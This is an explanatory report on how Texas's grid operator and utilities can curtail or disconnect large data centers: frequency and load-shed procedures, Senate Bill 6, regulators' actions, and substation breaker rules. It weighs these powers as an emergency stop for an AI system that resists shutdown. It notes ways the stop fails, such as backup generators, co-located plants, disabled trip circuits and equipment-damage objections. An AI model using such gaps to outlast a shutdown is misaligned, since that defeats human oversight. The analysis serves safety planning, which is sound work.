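# Grid operators' powers to disconnect large data centers, and their use as an AI emergency stop

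## How a grid operator cuts power to a customer

A grid operator is the organization that continuously balances supply and demand on an electricity network. In most of Texas, this is the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). When supply runs short and less drastic measures fail, a grid operator can order utilities to disconnect customers. Data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI systems, are now among the largest of those customers, and since 2025 Texas law has required large new ones to accept such cuts. Disconnection might in principle also serve as an AI emergency stop, a way to halt a dangerous AI system's computation quickly, even if the system resists.

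"Cutting the power" to a data center can mean curtailment, disconnection, or shutdown. Curtailment means reducing the power the site draws from the grid, either partly or completely. Disconnection means opening a breaker, a switch that can interrupt full current, so that no power flows between the grid and the site. Shutdown means the computers stop running, whatever their power source.

A site that draws 300 megawatts (MW) uses about as much power as 75,000 Texas homes at peak hours, by the rule of thumb in ERCOT's *2026 Energy Emergency Alert Overview* (2026). Its owner can cut its draw from the grid to zero by starting generators on the premises, and the computers will keep running. With enough fuel, they may also keep running after a disconnection. The grid operator has no reason to object, because the grid gets its 300 MW back either way. Under one voluntary program in the Texas law,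 large sites could ramp down or switch to backup generation when utilities ask, Utility Dive reported. Someone trying to stop an AI system needs the computers to stop, and nobody designed the grid's emergency procedures for that purpose.

### What frequency shows

Grids store little electricity compared with what they carry, so power plants have to produce almost exactly what customers use, second by second. The grid's frequency shows whether the two are in balance. American grids use alternating current, which reverses direction and back again 60 times a second, a frequency of 60 hertz (Hz). Large generators across the network spin in step with the current. When customers draw more than the plants supply, the extra energy comes from the generators' rotation, so they slow down and frequency falls across the whole network. Frequency rises when the plants supply too much.

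Small dips in grid frequency are routine. At 1:23 a.m. on November 5, 2026, Texas suddenly lost 660 MW of generation, about 1.5% of the 44,600 MW customers were using, and frequency fell to 59.958 Hz, according to ERCOT's *Public Notices* (2026). Three days earlier, a loss of 511 MW had lowered it to 59.967 Hz.

A large drop in frequency can cause further drops. Running at low speed can damage a turbine, so plants have protective relays, which automatically trip a breaker when a measurement crosses a set value. ERCOT's *Nodal Operating Guides* (2026) limit how soon those relays may act. A conventional plant must stay connected for at least nine minutes at 59.4 Hz, 30 seconds at 58.4 Hz, and two seconds at 58.0 Hz. At 57.5 Hz it may disconnect immediately. Each plant that disconnects worsens the shortage for the rest, and if this continues, the entire network blacks out. Operators deliberately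 disconnect some customers to prevent that.

### Who decides, who orders, who switches

The Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT), the state regulator, oversees ERCOT and the utilities and makes the rules they work under. ERCOT drafts its own detailed operating rules, which go through its committees and board and then need the PUCT's approval. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) documents one change to these operating rules, on how large computing sites must behave during brief grid disturbances.

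ERCOT gives the instructions in real time. The operators on shift do not have to call the regulator first. ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2004* (2025) gives them "clear decision-making authority" to protect system reliability and directs them to act without delay, up to and including cutting off customers. ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2038* (2026) sets out a desk procedure, in force since September 1, 2026. Its steps are numbered only for reference, so operators can choose the order, skip steps or add others.

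To cut power, ERCOT's operators send an order to another control room rather than opening the switches themselves. Transmission utilities (the companies and public bodies that own the high-voltage lines and substations) and the local distribution utilities they work with open the switches.

### The steps of a shortage

In a shortage, ERCOT's operators watch physical responsive capability (here called "reserves") most closely. ERCOT's *Leveraging Load Flexibility for Grid Reliability* (2026) defines it as the capacity on the system that can respond immediately to stop a fall in frequency. As reserves fall, ERCOT first brings more plants online and uses the standby capacity it has already bought. If reserves drop below 3,000 MW and are not expected to recover within 30 minutes, it can call on Emergency Response Service, a program whose customers have contracted to cut their use or run their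 own generators at 10 or 30 minutes' notice.

The grid operator then issues energy emergency alerts, which are graded warnings that reserves are running out. ERCOT has three levels. Low reserves trigger the first two only if ERCOT expects reserves not to recover within 30 minutes.

| Alert level | Trigger | What becomes available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserves below 2,500 MW | Up to 1,220 MW of imports from neighboring grids; up to 2,184 MW from plants that can switch between grids |
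| 2 | Reserves below 2,000 MW, or frequency below 59.91 Hz for 15 minutes | Up to 1,000 MW from large industrial customers that ERCOT pays to cut back; 70–300 MW from utilities' own load programs; 1,200–1,300 MW from lowering the voltage slightly; public appeals to save power |
| 3 | Reserves below 1,500 MW, or frequency below 59.8 Hz for any length of time | Firm load shed |

These thresholds are a matter of judgment, and ERCOT has raised them. Level 1 used to start at 2,300 MW and level 2 at 1,750 MW. According to Voice of Denton's *ERCOT Updates Emergency Reserve Requirements*, ERCOT's chief operating officer, Woody Rickerson, attributed the change to a different mix of power plants.

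Before level 3, nearly every customer that loses power has agreed to it in advance, usually for money. Firm load shed is involuntary. ERCOT orders utilities to disconnect customers in blocks of 100 MW, aiming to restore frequency to at least 59.91 Hz and reserves to 1,500 MW within 30 minutes. ERCOT can skip levels, and it must go straight to level 3 if frequency settles below 59.5 Hz.

### Orders and relays

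People have to relay ERCOT's instructions, and the deadlines allow time for this. Each utility must start without delay. Under ERCOT's guide, it has up to 30 minutes to finish whatever it can switch remotely from its control room, and up to an hour for the rest.

A sudden collapse in frequency would be over long before then, so utilities also fit automatic under-frequency relays to circuits carrying at least a quarter of all demand. In the August 2026 edition of the guide, the relays must drop at least 5% of a utility's load when frequency reaches 59.3 Hz, a total of 15% by 58.9 Hz and 25% by 58.5 Hz, with two further settings in between. They have half a second to trip, plus a sixth of a second for the relay and breaker to operate. Utilities may also add a slower set for when frequency stays at 59.5 Hz for a minute and a half or more. ERCOT's *Summary of Nodal Operating Guide Revisions*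 (2024) describes a change to five main steps of 5% each, due no earlier than October 1, 2026.

The relays respond only to frequency, so an operator cannot use them to disconnect a particular customer at a particular moment. They will not act while the grid is running normally at 60 Hz.

### How the cuts reach particular customers

If ERCOT orders utilities to shed 1,000 MW of load, it divides the total among them by each one's share of demand at the previous seasonal peak, using separate tables for summer and winter. A utility with 10% of the peak must cut 100 MW. The utility decides where to make the cuts, and ERCOT says it has no oversight of the utilities' outage plans.

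A utility filling that quota normally cuts power to neighborhood circuits. Each carries only a few megawatts, so the utility can cut roughly the amount it needs, then after a while restore those circuits and cut others. It tries to spare circuits that feed hospitals and other critical services, and those with under-frequency relays, which it may need later. Big factories and data centers don't fit this scheme well. They usually take power directly from the high-voltage network through their own substations rather than from neighborhood circuits, and a large plant can't easily stop and restart as outages rotate. Some of the largest will also have stopped drawing power already, because ERCOT pays them to do so at level 2. None of this legally exempts large customers, and ERCOT's overview lists industrial customers among those that controlled outages affect.

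The arrangement becomes awkward when one customer dwarfs the rest. ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2025), written for a rule change that a Texas electric cooperative proposed, works through the arithmetic. A utility with 200 MW of demand gains a new customer that uses 800 MW. An order to shed 5% used to cost it 10 MW and now costs it 50 MW. If the new customer has already gone off voluntarily, that 50 MW has to come from the original 200 MW, a quarter of everything those older customers use. (The same is true if the big customer is still running and the utility leaves it alone.)

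The remedy in the rule change is a new category of large customer that volunteers to cut back early, when reserves fall below 3,100 MW, and is therefore left out of the calculation. Curtailment and disconnection are separate steps for these customers. The customer first receives an instruction and has 30 minutes to reduce its own consumption. If it fails to comply, ERCOT may instruct the transmission utility to disconnect it remotely. As of June 2026, ERCOT had not yet built the category into its systems.

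### The storm of February 2021

ERCOT has ordered firm load shed four times: 500 MW in 1989, 1,000 MW in 2006, 4,000 MW in 2011 and 20,000 MW in February 2021. The last of these shaped Texas policy. The official account is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint inquiry by staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids.

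Extreme cold froze power plants and cut their supply of natural gas. For more than two days, an average of 34,000 MW of ERCOT's generation was out of service, nearly half its record winter demand. Early on February 15, the grid's frequency fell to a low of 59.3 Hz, according to *2021 Cold Weather*, a set of slides by Coleman, NERC's chief technical advisor. That frequency triggers the first stage of automatic relays and is within the range where plants may begin to disconnect themselves after nine minutes. The Dallas Fed, the regional arm of the US central bank, describes the grid as having been "minutes away from complete failure", and the nine-minute limit is probably the best explanation of that phrase.

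The operators' orders kept the grid from collapsing. ERCOT shed load for nearly three days, with a peak of 20,000 MW. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

According to FERC and NERC, rotation largely broke down because utilities had too few circuits left to swap. On February 15 and 16, ERCOT's orders covered between 14% and 28% of demand. Utilities had to reserve another 25% for the under-frequency relays, and more for critical customers. At the worst point, more than half of all demand was either already cut off or supposed to be off limits. Utilities eventually cut some of the relay circuits too. Oncor, the utility that serves Dallas, similarly said in E&E News' *Texas grid crisis exposes environmental justice rifts* that it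 had to drop so much load for so long that it could not rotate the outages as planned.

The division of labor between ERCOT, which orders load shed, and the utilities, which choose the circuits to cut, also caused harm. ERCOT had not foreseen that its orders would black out some natural gas facilities, and most of those the inquiry surveyed had no protection from load shed. The cuts contributed to the fall in gas supply to power plants that ERCOT needed back online, though how much they contributed is unknown.

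Accounts differ on which customers lost power during the storm. Travis Kavulla, a vice president of the power company NRG Energy, told Utility Dive that millions of households lost power while nearby industrial sites kept running. The Dallas Fed, by contrast, says utilities cut off most industrial customers and many residential ones. FERC and NERC report that some outages persisted on February 18, after ERCOT had lifted its orders, partly because large industrial facilities had not yet come back, so at least some of them had been off. Kavulla cited the storm in support of Senate Bill 6, the 2025 law that requires new sites of 75 MW or more to accept curtailment during firm load shed. He is not a neutral source, since analysts expected NRG to benefit from the law. But his account fits the way utilities ordinarily share out cuts, because a plant with its own high-voltage supply stays outside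 the rotation unless someone has arranged otherwise.

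## The Texas law of 2025 on cutting off large new users

The Texas Senate passed Senate Bill 6 by a vote of 31–0 in March 2025. The House passed an amended version 103–25 in late May, and the Senate accepted the amendments two days later, again 31–0, according to the vote record in the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*. The bill became law in June.

Most of the act deals with planning and money. A developer who wants to connect a large new site must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and show control of the land, and the PUCT must review who pays for new transmission lines. Four easily confused provisions allow someone to reduce the power that a large site takes from the grid.

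| Section | Who it covers | Trigger | Notice | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39.170(a) | Customers that connect to the high-voltage network after December 31, 2025, with two exemptions | Firm load shed | No minimum; the utility confers with the customer where feasible | None |
| 39.170(b) | Sites of 75 MW or more that volunteer | An anticipated emergency | At least 24 hours | Yes, through competitive bidding |
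| 39.169 | New sites of 75 MW or more that pair up with an existing power plant | Events that the PUCT specifies for each site | Varies by site | None required |
| 37.0561(e) | New or expanded sites of 75 MW or more whose backup generators can carry at least half their demand | ERCOT has used all the help it can buy on the market, except services that respond to frequency | "Reasonable notice" | None |

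The PUCT has already used section 39.169, in a July 2026 order about a data center beside a wind farm. Section 39.170(a) applies most widely, because it covers any customer that connects at high voltage after 2025. It is also the provision written for firm load shed.

### From "disconnected" to "curtailed"

The bill was stricter when it was filed on February 12, 2025. That version of King and Schwertner's *S.B. No. 6* required utilities serving large customers at high voltage to install equipment, or make someone else install it, before the customer joined the grid. The equipment had to allow the load to be "remotely disconnected" during firm load shed, which in practice means a breaker that a person in a distant control room can open.

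A month later a Senate committee voted 10–0 for a substitute, King's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), that revised the passage to require utilities to develop a protocol as well as install "any necessary equipment", so that the load could be "curtailed". The substitute also required utilities to confer with the customer. The House committee's version in May, King's *C.S.S.B. No. 6*, kept this wording almost unchanged. The final act makes the equipment part of the protocol, requiring each utility to develop "a protocol, including the installation of any necessary equipment or technology", that allows curtailment during firm load shed.

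"Curtailed" is a looser word. It covers opening a breaker, which takes a site's draw to zero, but also a data center's own staff shutting down half the servers or switching to generators. Under the bill as filed, a utility would have needed a switch it could operate remotely. Under the act, the "necessary" equipment might amount to very little, because the PUCT and ERCOT could accept a written procedure in which the utility phones the data center and the data center reduces its draw.

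The change was probably made because a sudden loss of power is hard on a customer's equipment, and an orderly reduction gives the grid the same relief. It matters a lot to anyone who wants the computers to stop, because the enacted version guarantees only that a new site's draw can be reduced, while the filed version would at least have guaranteed a means of separating the site from the grid.

Every version limited the requirement to firm load shed, so the stronger wording would have put switches at more sites without creating any new reason to use them. Utilities can still open a breaker under the softer wording, because they could already disconnect customers to carry out a load shed order before 2025 and nothing in the act removes that power. ERCOT's Planning Guide, which sets technical conditions for connecting to its network, also has its own breaker requirements.

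A utility must confer with the customer "to the extent feasible" so that they shed load in a coordinated way. This duty is weak, because the customer gets no veto and a utility could argue in a fast-moving emergency that there was no time to talk. The act does not specify whether they should confer when the utility writes the protocol, when it cuts the load, or both. A sensible utility would do most of this beforehand, since ERCOT's deadlines leave little time once the order comes.

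### Who does the cutting

Some accounts of the law suggest that ERCOT itself can now switch data centers off. Utility Dive, reporting on the wind farm case, described the law as "giving the grid operator the authority to disconnect data centers during grid emergencies". That is a fair summary of what might happen to a data center in an emergency, but it leaves out how the data center would be disconnected.

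Section 39.170(a) directs the PUCT to require ERCOT to ensure that each utility develops a protocol, which the utility then applies to its customers. The subsection does not give ERCOT direct control over customers' supply. It also does not let ERCOT order cuts in any new circumstances, because firm load shed must already be under way. In ordinary conditions, when reserves are adequate and frequency is near 60 Hz, the subsection gives nobody the power to reduce a data center's supply.

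The law requires utilities to have a procedure for cutting off new large customers. Utilities normally cut neighborhood circuits first, and might otherwise have had no procedure for a customer with its own high-voltage supply. The utility still decides on a given day whether to use the procedure or cut neighborhood circuits instead, at least until the PUCT or ERCOT adds an instruction on that point.

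ERCOT currently has to go through a data center's utility to get it to cut back in an emergency, according to KERA News' *Texas energy agencies respond to governor's data center directive*. In a July 2026 letter to the governor, PUCT chairman Thomas Gleeson said that state regulators should be able to contact data centers directly and ask them to cut back.

Texas has separate rules on ride-through, which means staying connected during brief electrical disturbances. Under these rules, ERCOT can order a large site off the grid even when there is no power shortage, but only if it judges that the site poses an imminent risk to the grid's reliability. It can keep the site off until the customer shows that it complies, according to the consultancy Kenteel Engineering, quoted in Utility Dive.

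The subsection also sets no penalty for a data center that refuses to cooperate. It places duties only on the PUCT, ERCOT and the utilities. The House committee's version paired it with a tougher voluntary program. A customer could have moved ahead in the connection queue by committing for at least ten years to reduce its load, or run entirely on backup generators, whenever ERCOT directed. The PUCT would have set financial penalties for customers that broke this commitment. The final act omits the program. If a customer covered by section 39.170(a) ignores a request to curtail, the utility's remaining option is to disconnect it physically, which requires a breaker the utility can open.

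### Which customers the law covers

Most of Senate Bill 6 applies to loads of 75 MW or more, but section 39.170(a), which covers utilities "serving a transmission-voltage customer", gives no minimum size. Descriptions of the act usually give 75 MW as the size at which it begins to apply. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, for example, says it creates disclosure and curtailment obligations for loads of that size and above.

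The drafting history suggests that the 75 MW threshold was left out deliberately. The bill as filed applied the requirement only to customers above that threshold, and the Senate committee removed the limit in March. The next subsection, on the paid program, does specify 75 MW. *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, from the law firm Butler Snow, also describes the provision as covering all non-critical loads connected at transmission voltage after 2025.

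In its slides, the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT, 2025) puts the requirement under a heading about "transmission-voltage loads" but then says that it applies to "large loads". The second term may be shorthand, since the section of the code is titled "Large Load Demand Management Service". As written, the law covers a new 40 MW data center or factory with a high-voltage connection, though the PUCT could try to narrow the scope by rule. The exact scope matters little for the biggest AI sites, which are far above 75 MW.

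The subsection applies only to loads that connect after December 31, 2025. It is less clear how it treats older sites that expand. Section 37.0561 expressly covers a "new or expanded interconnection", while section 39.170(a) does not mention expansion. An owner who adds a second building to a 2024 campus might argue that the subsection covers only the new building's load, or even none of the campus's load.

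A utility can still cut off an older site outside the subsection if ERCOT orders firm load shed. The subsection does not require the utility to work out in advance how it would do so.

The law exempts only critical industrial customers (broadly, plants where losing power would endanger people on the premises) and natural gas facilities that the state has designated as critical. The gas exemption guards against a repeat of February 2021, when gas facilities lost power in the blackouts. Neither exemption mentions data centers.

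The act extends sections 39.169 and 39.170 to city-owned utilities and electric cooperatives, which are exempt from much of this chapter of the Texas code. A developer therefore cannot avoid the requirement by building in their territory.

### How much load predates the cutoff

In August 2026, ERCOT was considering requests to connect about 474 gigawatts (GW, or thousands of megawatts), more than five times its record demand, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). About 90% of this, or roughly 427 GW, was for data centers.

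Requests under study in the queue rose from just under 72 GW to more than 200 GW in the 11 months to October 2025, according to Henry's *Large Load Update*, which draws on an ERCOT presentation. Eighty of the projects would each draw more than 1 GW, and most were planned to start up by the second quarter of 2028. According to the law firm White & Case, ERCOT cited more than 233 GW of pending applications in the wind farm case. The August figure is about twice that.

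Developers will build far less than the full data center queue. Some request connections in several places for a single project, and the act now makes them disclose substantially similar requests in Texas. Even so, the queue is much larger than the data center load already running. At 1:23 a.m. on November 5, 2026, all users of ERCOT's grid together were drawing 44.6 GW. Data centers run through the night, so that total included their grid use along with that of homes, hospitals and refineries. The exempt data centers, which connected before 2026, must therefore draw well under 44.6 GW. If developers build even a tenth of the queue, that would add about 43 GW, and the sites covered by the law would very probably draw more power than the exempt ones.

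For now, the law probably does not cover most of the data center capacity running in Texas. It has applied to new connections only since the start of 2026, and in August the governor ordered that no data center project move forward until the state had audited the queue. This limits the value of section 39.170(a) as a safeguard in the near term.

### Putting the requirement into force

The load shed requirement in Senate Bill 6 takes time to have any effect because the PUCT must direct ERCOT to make utilities write the protocols. In July 2026, more than a year after the bill became law, ERCOT had not begun its part. ERCOT's *89th Legislative Session* (2026), a status list of its tasks under recent legislation, marks the requirement as "Not Started". It gives no completion date and describes the work as conditional on direction from the PUCT.

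ERCOT was also following a PUCT proceeding to find out whether new customers need more breaker equipment than its Planning Guide already requires, with a target date of November 2026. The act's looser wording left open a question that the original bill would have settled, and regulators are now answering it through technical rules.

The act calls for any necessary equipment to be in place before a customer connects, and it covers customers who connect from January 1, 2026. Customers who connected in the first half of 2026 did so before ERCOT had started to write the requirement for utility protocols. A utility with a suitable breaker could still disconnect them in an emergency, but under the older load shed rules.

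In August 2026 the PUCT proposed Rule 25.521, part of which deals with load shed. The proposal was a first step toward protocols. ERCOT was waiting for the PUCT's direction before setting a requirement for utilities to follow, and both ERCOT's rules and the utilities' own procedures were still to come.

The act's other curtailment powers were at different stages in July. ERCOT had finished its interim process for reviewing data centers that pair up with existing power plants, which allowed the wind farm case to go ahead. It was still designing the paid program and deciding when in a shortage to warn sites with backup generators that they might have to use them.

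Some of the work on backup generators was waiting for the PUCT's general standards for connecting large customers, which the PUCT adopted on September 18, 2026, in a milder form than it had proposed in March. DiGangi (2026) reported in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* that the PUCT dropped a nonrefundable connection fee and gave developers more time to meet deadlines for starting up.

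### The regulators ask for more power

Meanwhile, data centers became a political problem in Texas, mostly because of electricity bills and water. On June 10, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the PUCT to make data centers pay in full for the electrical infrastructure they need, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans*. His letter (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) also asked the PUCT and ERCOT for a joint memorandum by July 17 identifying "statutory limitations" on what they could do, which gave the regulators a chance to ask for new powers.

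Texas Policy Research's *Texas PUC Responds to Abbott on Data Centers* describes three recommendations in the PUCT's reply to Governor Abbott. The first is to give the PUCT clearer authority to set reliability requirements for large computing sites directly, rather than through utilities. The second is to require these sites to register with the PUCT and ERCOT. The third is to extend the Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act, which applies to power plants and transmission companies, to large data centers as well. The act bars agreements that give certain foreign-linked companies access to or control over critical infrastructure.

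Direct authority would matter most for curtailment. If ERCOT could contact data centers directly in an emergency, as Gleeson wants, it could ask a site to reduce its draw without first finding the right person at a utility. But the site would still have to make the reduction itself, and if it ignored the message, ERCOT would still have to ask the utility to open a breaker. Power to set binding requirements could go further, since lawmakers could attach penalties to them.

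The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers* (2026) presents the reply as a list of achievements. The actions "taken and underway" include a mandate that new data centers reduce their power quickly when ERCOT instructs them. For firm load shed, "underway" overstates the progress, since ERCOT's own list from the same month showed the utility protocols as not started.

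On August 3 Abbott went further and ordered an audit of every data center project in the connection process. Projects that fail to meet the state's requirements are to be denied a connection. Cobler (2026), in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*, reported that the audit covers up to 300 projects, most of them data centers. ERCOT had already planned to examine some of them, but the governor's order changed the timetable and added requirements. Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*, reported that ERCOT aimed to finish by December. Officials warned that the pause could affect ERCOT's long-term demand forecast.

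The audit may be useful beyond the question of bills, because it would help the state identify which data centers could keep running without the grid. Each project must report how much power it expects to use, how much it plans to generate on site and how, and who owns or controls it. The state could combine this information with the backup generator disclosures that Senate Bill 6 requires. In his letter ordering the audit, Abbott said the information would inform his work with the legislature (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026).

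Lawmakers next meet in January 2027, and Troutman Pepper Locke expects the PUCT to seek wider authority over the industry then. In a Houston Public Media report, Joshua Rhodes, an energy researcher at the University of Texas, said that data centers are polling badly and that he expects bills to "inject some discipline into this market". Texas Policy Research, which favors lighter regulation, wants lawmakers to avoid rules written only for data centers because such rules could become a template for regulating other industries.

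The reach of any new curtailment authority depends heavily on whether it exempts customers connected before a certain date. Section 39.170(a) applies only to customers that connect after 2025, but a general power to set reliability requirements for data centers could also cover those already connected.

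## The breaker at the substation and who can open it

ERCOT's Planning Guide requires large new sites to have a breaker that the utility can operate from its control room. The customer usually pays for the breaker and may own it, but the utility controls it.

### From the transmission line to the data hall

CenterPoint Energy's *Specification for Customer-Owned Substation Design* (2026) shows how the connection works in the Houston area, where CenterPoint is the transmission utility. CenterPoint's 138-kilovolt (kV) wires end at a steel structure in the customer's substation. The customer owns nearly everything beyond those wires except some of the metering and communications equipment. The customer's transformers lower the voltage, and its main switchgear divides the power among feeders, the cables that run to individual buildings. Inside the buildings, the power passes through more transformers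 and battery-backed supplies before it reaches the servers.

| Where power can be interrupted | Owner | Who normally does it |
|---|---|---|
| Breakers at the far ends of the transmission lines | Usually the utility | The utility, but this takes the lines out of service too |
| Disconnect switches where the lines enter the site's substation | Customer | Workers on site, usually after a breaker has stopped the current |
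| High-voltage breakers in the site's substation | Customer | The utility's control room, or protective relays |
| Main breakers on the low-voltage side of the transformers | Customer | The customer's staff, or protective relays |
| Feeder breakers and equipment in the data halls | Customer | The customer's staff, or protective relays |

The high-voltage breakers are normally the last point on this path that the utility controls. Backup generators usually connect on the customer's side, so opening these breakers does not stop the generators.

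Ownership differs where a data center shares its site with a power plant. If together they total 75 MW or more, CenterPoint builds or expands the station that connects them to the grid.

### What the Planning Guide requires

The breaker rule is section 9.2.5 of ERCOT's *Planning Guide* (2026), in the August 2026 edition. For a large load with no power plant beside it, the rule applies at each "service delivery point", the place where the utility hands over power. The customer's connection there must permanently include "one or more breakers" that meet three conditions:

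- They can interrupt fault current, the surge that flows in a short circuit. CenterPoint's breakers must be able to interrupt 63,000 amperes, though they carry at most about 4,000 in normal use.
- They can isolate the site from the grid without interrupting the flow on the transmission lines that feed it.
- They are under the remote control of the transmission operator, which in practice means the control room that runs the utility's network.

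The second condition makes a disconnection much less disruptive for everyone else. If a utility had to switch off a transmission line to cut off one data center, it might overload other lines or black out other customers, so its operators would have good reason to hesitate.

This part of the Planning Guide requires the breakers but leaves it to other rules to specify who may order them open, and for what reason. A draft of a parallel rule for power plants, in ERCOT's *ROS Report* (2025), did specify that the breakers must be able to operate remotely "to comply with an instruction from ERCOT". For large loads, the duty to obey comes from ERCOT's main rulebook, the Nodal Protocols.

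A separate paragraph covers large loads that share a site with a power plant or a grid battery. Their breakers must isolate the load without isolating any generators, because in a shortage ERCOT wants to remove the data center's demand while keeping the plant's output flowing to the grid. The breakers must also be remotely controllable at the direction of a qualified scheduling entity (QSE), a company that represents plants or customers in ERCOT's market and receives ERCOT's instructions.

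The effect of a disconnection at such a site depends on which breaker opens. If the utility opens the breakers between the whole site and the grid, the data center and the power plant stay connected, and the plant may be able to keep the computers running. If the QSE opens the breaker for the load alone, the data center loses both the grid and the plant, leaving only its batteries and backup generators. The second breaker is therefore more useful for stopping the computers, but the QSE may work for the owner of the plant or the data center.

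ERCOT's breaker rule applies only to loads of 75 MW or more. Section 39.170(a) of the Texas law has no minimum size, so it can also apply to smaller data centers with a high-voltage connection.

### The steel mills' objection

ERCOT proposed the rule in 2024 as part of Planning Guide Revision Request 115 (PGRR115), a larger package on how utilities should study and connect large loads. In July, a group of steel producers objected to the breakers. ERCOT Steel Mills' *PGRR Comments* (2024) called remote disconnection without notice "extremely dangerous" and potentially life-threatening. The group wanted the utility to operate the breakers manually instead, following standard safety procedures.

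The danger is plausible in a steel mill, where people work near molten metal and rely on electric cranes and cooling pumps. The rule treats data centers as large loads too, but the danger there is probably much smaller because most have backup batteries and generators.

In August, ERCOT's *PGRR Comments* (2024) rejected the change, arguing that manual operation would slow utilities down when the rule was meant to let them act faster once someone had identified a threat to the grid. ERCOT also said remote control was already established practice. It had required something similar of power plants since June 2018 and of large loads since March 25, 2022, when it set up an interim process for connecting them.

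ERCOT also argued that a compulsory warning would conflict with Section 6.5.7.9 of the Nodal Protocols, which requires a utility or QSE to comply "promptly" with ERCOT's instructions. It concluded that workers had enough protection. The same section lets a utility or QSE disregard an instruction if obeying it would unduly threaten safety or damage equipment, and PUCT rule 25.200(d)(2) already requires the utility to give affected customers as much notice of an interruption as practicable.

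In their September *PGRR Comments* (2024), ERCOT Steel Mills offered a compromise: they accepted remote operation but asked for at least 30 minutes' notice. This would have been a large concession for ERCOT, because utilities have only 30 minutes to finish any load shed they can switch remotely. A utility that gave the full warning would have had no time left to cut off that customer within the deadline.

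In November, ERCOT's *PGRR Comments* (2024) listed the suggestions ERCOT had accepted from the mills and two utilities, none of which concerned control of the breakers. The mills tried again in December to strike the remote operation requirement. On February 6, 2025, the ERCOT subcommittee responsible for reliability voted unanimously for the package. A second unanimous vote on March 6 added a small clarification, requested by the mills, to a different paragraph. The PUCT approved the package in May 2025, according to ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025).

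The mills therefore lost on remote control, and the rule contains no fixed notice period. The unanimous votes don't show that the mills changed their minds, since the package covered many other things and they may have found the rest acceptable.

Senate Bill 6 leaves out data centers that connected before 2026. Those of 75 MW or more that went through the interim process should still have a remotely operated breaker, if utilities applied the requirement consistently. Sites from before March 2022 may also have one, but the interim requirement did not oblige them to.

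### How CenterPoint applies the rule

The phrase "one or more breakers" leaves most of the engineering to the utilities. CenterPoint, for example, revised its standard on April 7, 2026 to incorporate PGRR115. Under the revised standard, a substation that serves less than 75 MW through one or two transformers can use a simple loop-tap layout. At 75 MW or more, the customer must build a ring bus or a more elaborate breaker-and-a-half layout. An existing customer whose load grows past 75 MW must convert its substation.

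In a ring bus, the breakers form a closed loop, with the transmission lines and transformers attached at points between them. Opening the breakers on both sides of a transformer isolates it and leaves the rest of the loop working. CenterPoint's drawings for a site with two incoming lines label three of the breakers A, B and C. Breaker A is between the two lines, and B and C are between the lines and the customer's transformers. If the utility opens B and C and leaves A closed, the whole site loses its grid supply, but power still flows from one line to the other, so the layout can meet ERCOT's condition about not interrupting the lines.

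CenterPoint must have control of every breaker and disconnect switch needed to keep the network connected or to carry out ERCOT's instructions. Several details of the design make it more likely that a breaker will open when CenterPoint tells it to:

- Each breaker has two trip circuits with independent controls, so one can fail without disabling the other.
- The breaker must be "trip-free", which means that an order to open takes effect even if someone is holding the control to close it.
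- Many breakers come with a switch that selects local or remote control. The customer must bypass it, so nobody can block remote commands by leaving it on "local".
- The customer must tell CenterPoint's control room immediately if communications equipment fails, and must give CenterPoint access to the substation at all hours.

All of this still depends on the customer's equipment. The customer installs and checks the wiring and owns the protective relays, although CenterPoint sets the ones that protect its lines. Someone with access to the customer's control building could probably disable the trip circuits. Many high-voltage breakers also use a gas to extinguish the electric arc that forms as they open, and the customer can choose whether the breaker trips automatically or is blocked from tripping when the gas runs low. With the second setting, a breaker that had leaked too much gas would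 not open on a remote command. The utility could then open breakers further away, but it might have to take a line out of service.

These safeguards are adequate for a power shortage, because the utility can disconnect another customer if one breaker fails. An emergency stop for a particular data center would need more, because disconnecting a different site would not help.

### From ERCOT's instruction to an open breaker

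A disconnection of a large load in CenterPoint's territory would go roughly as follows, if the site has no power plant:

1. **ERCOT instructs the utility.** The order is usually for a number of megawatts, though in a few cases ERCOT can name a particular site.
2. **The utility's operator prepares to act.** The operator works out which breakers to open, checks the effect on the network and warns the customer if there is time. The operator can refuse if the disconnection would create an undue danger to people or equipment.
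3. **The control room sends the command.** It travels over the utility's communications link to a remote terminal unit, a small computer in the customer's substation that passes commands to the breakers. This should take seconds.
4. **The breakers open.** CenterPoint requires them to interrupt the current within three cycles. At 60 cycles a second, that is 0.05 seconds.
5. **The operator confirms it.** The same link carries back the position of the breakers and the measured current. CenterPoint may also require sites of 75 MW or more to have recorders that log the sequence of events, which help engineers check afterwards what happened and when.
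6. **The utility and the customer arrange reconnection.** The customer has to coordinate with CenterPoint's control room before it energizes its high-voltage equipment again. After a load shed, ERCOT must also have released the utility from its order.

If the site shares its connection with a power plant, ERCOT would instead instruct the QSE to cut the load, and the QSE would order the load's breaker opened.

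People's actions take up almost all of the time needed to disconnect a site. The 30-minute limit for remote switching is 36,000 times as long as the breaker needs, but it covers a whole block of cuts, perhaps across dozens of circuits, so it is a poor estimate for a single site. If ERCOT named one data center and the utility had no objection, disconnection would probably take a few minutes from the call, though this is an estimate, not a measured time. A dispute over safety could make it take much longer.

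The safety exception exists for good reasons, but "undue damage to equipment" is open to interpretation, and the owner of a data center full of expensive hardware could argue that disconnection would cause it. The utility or QSE that received the instruction, not the data center, decides whether the exception applies. Even so, a utility might pause to check with ERCOT if the owner calls to warn of damage.

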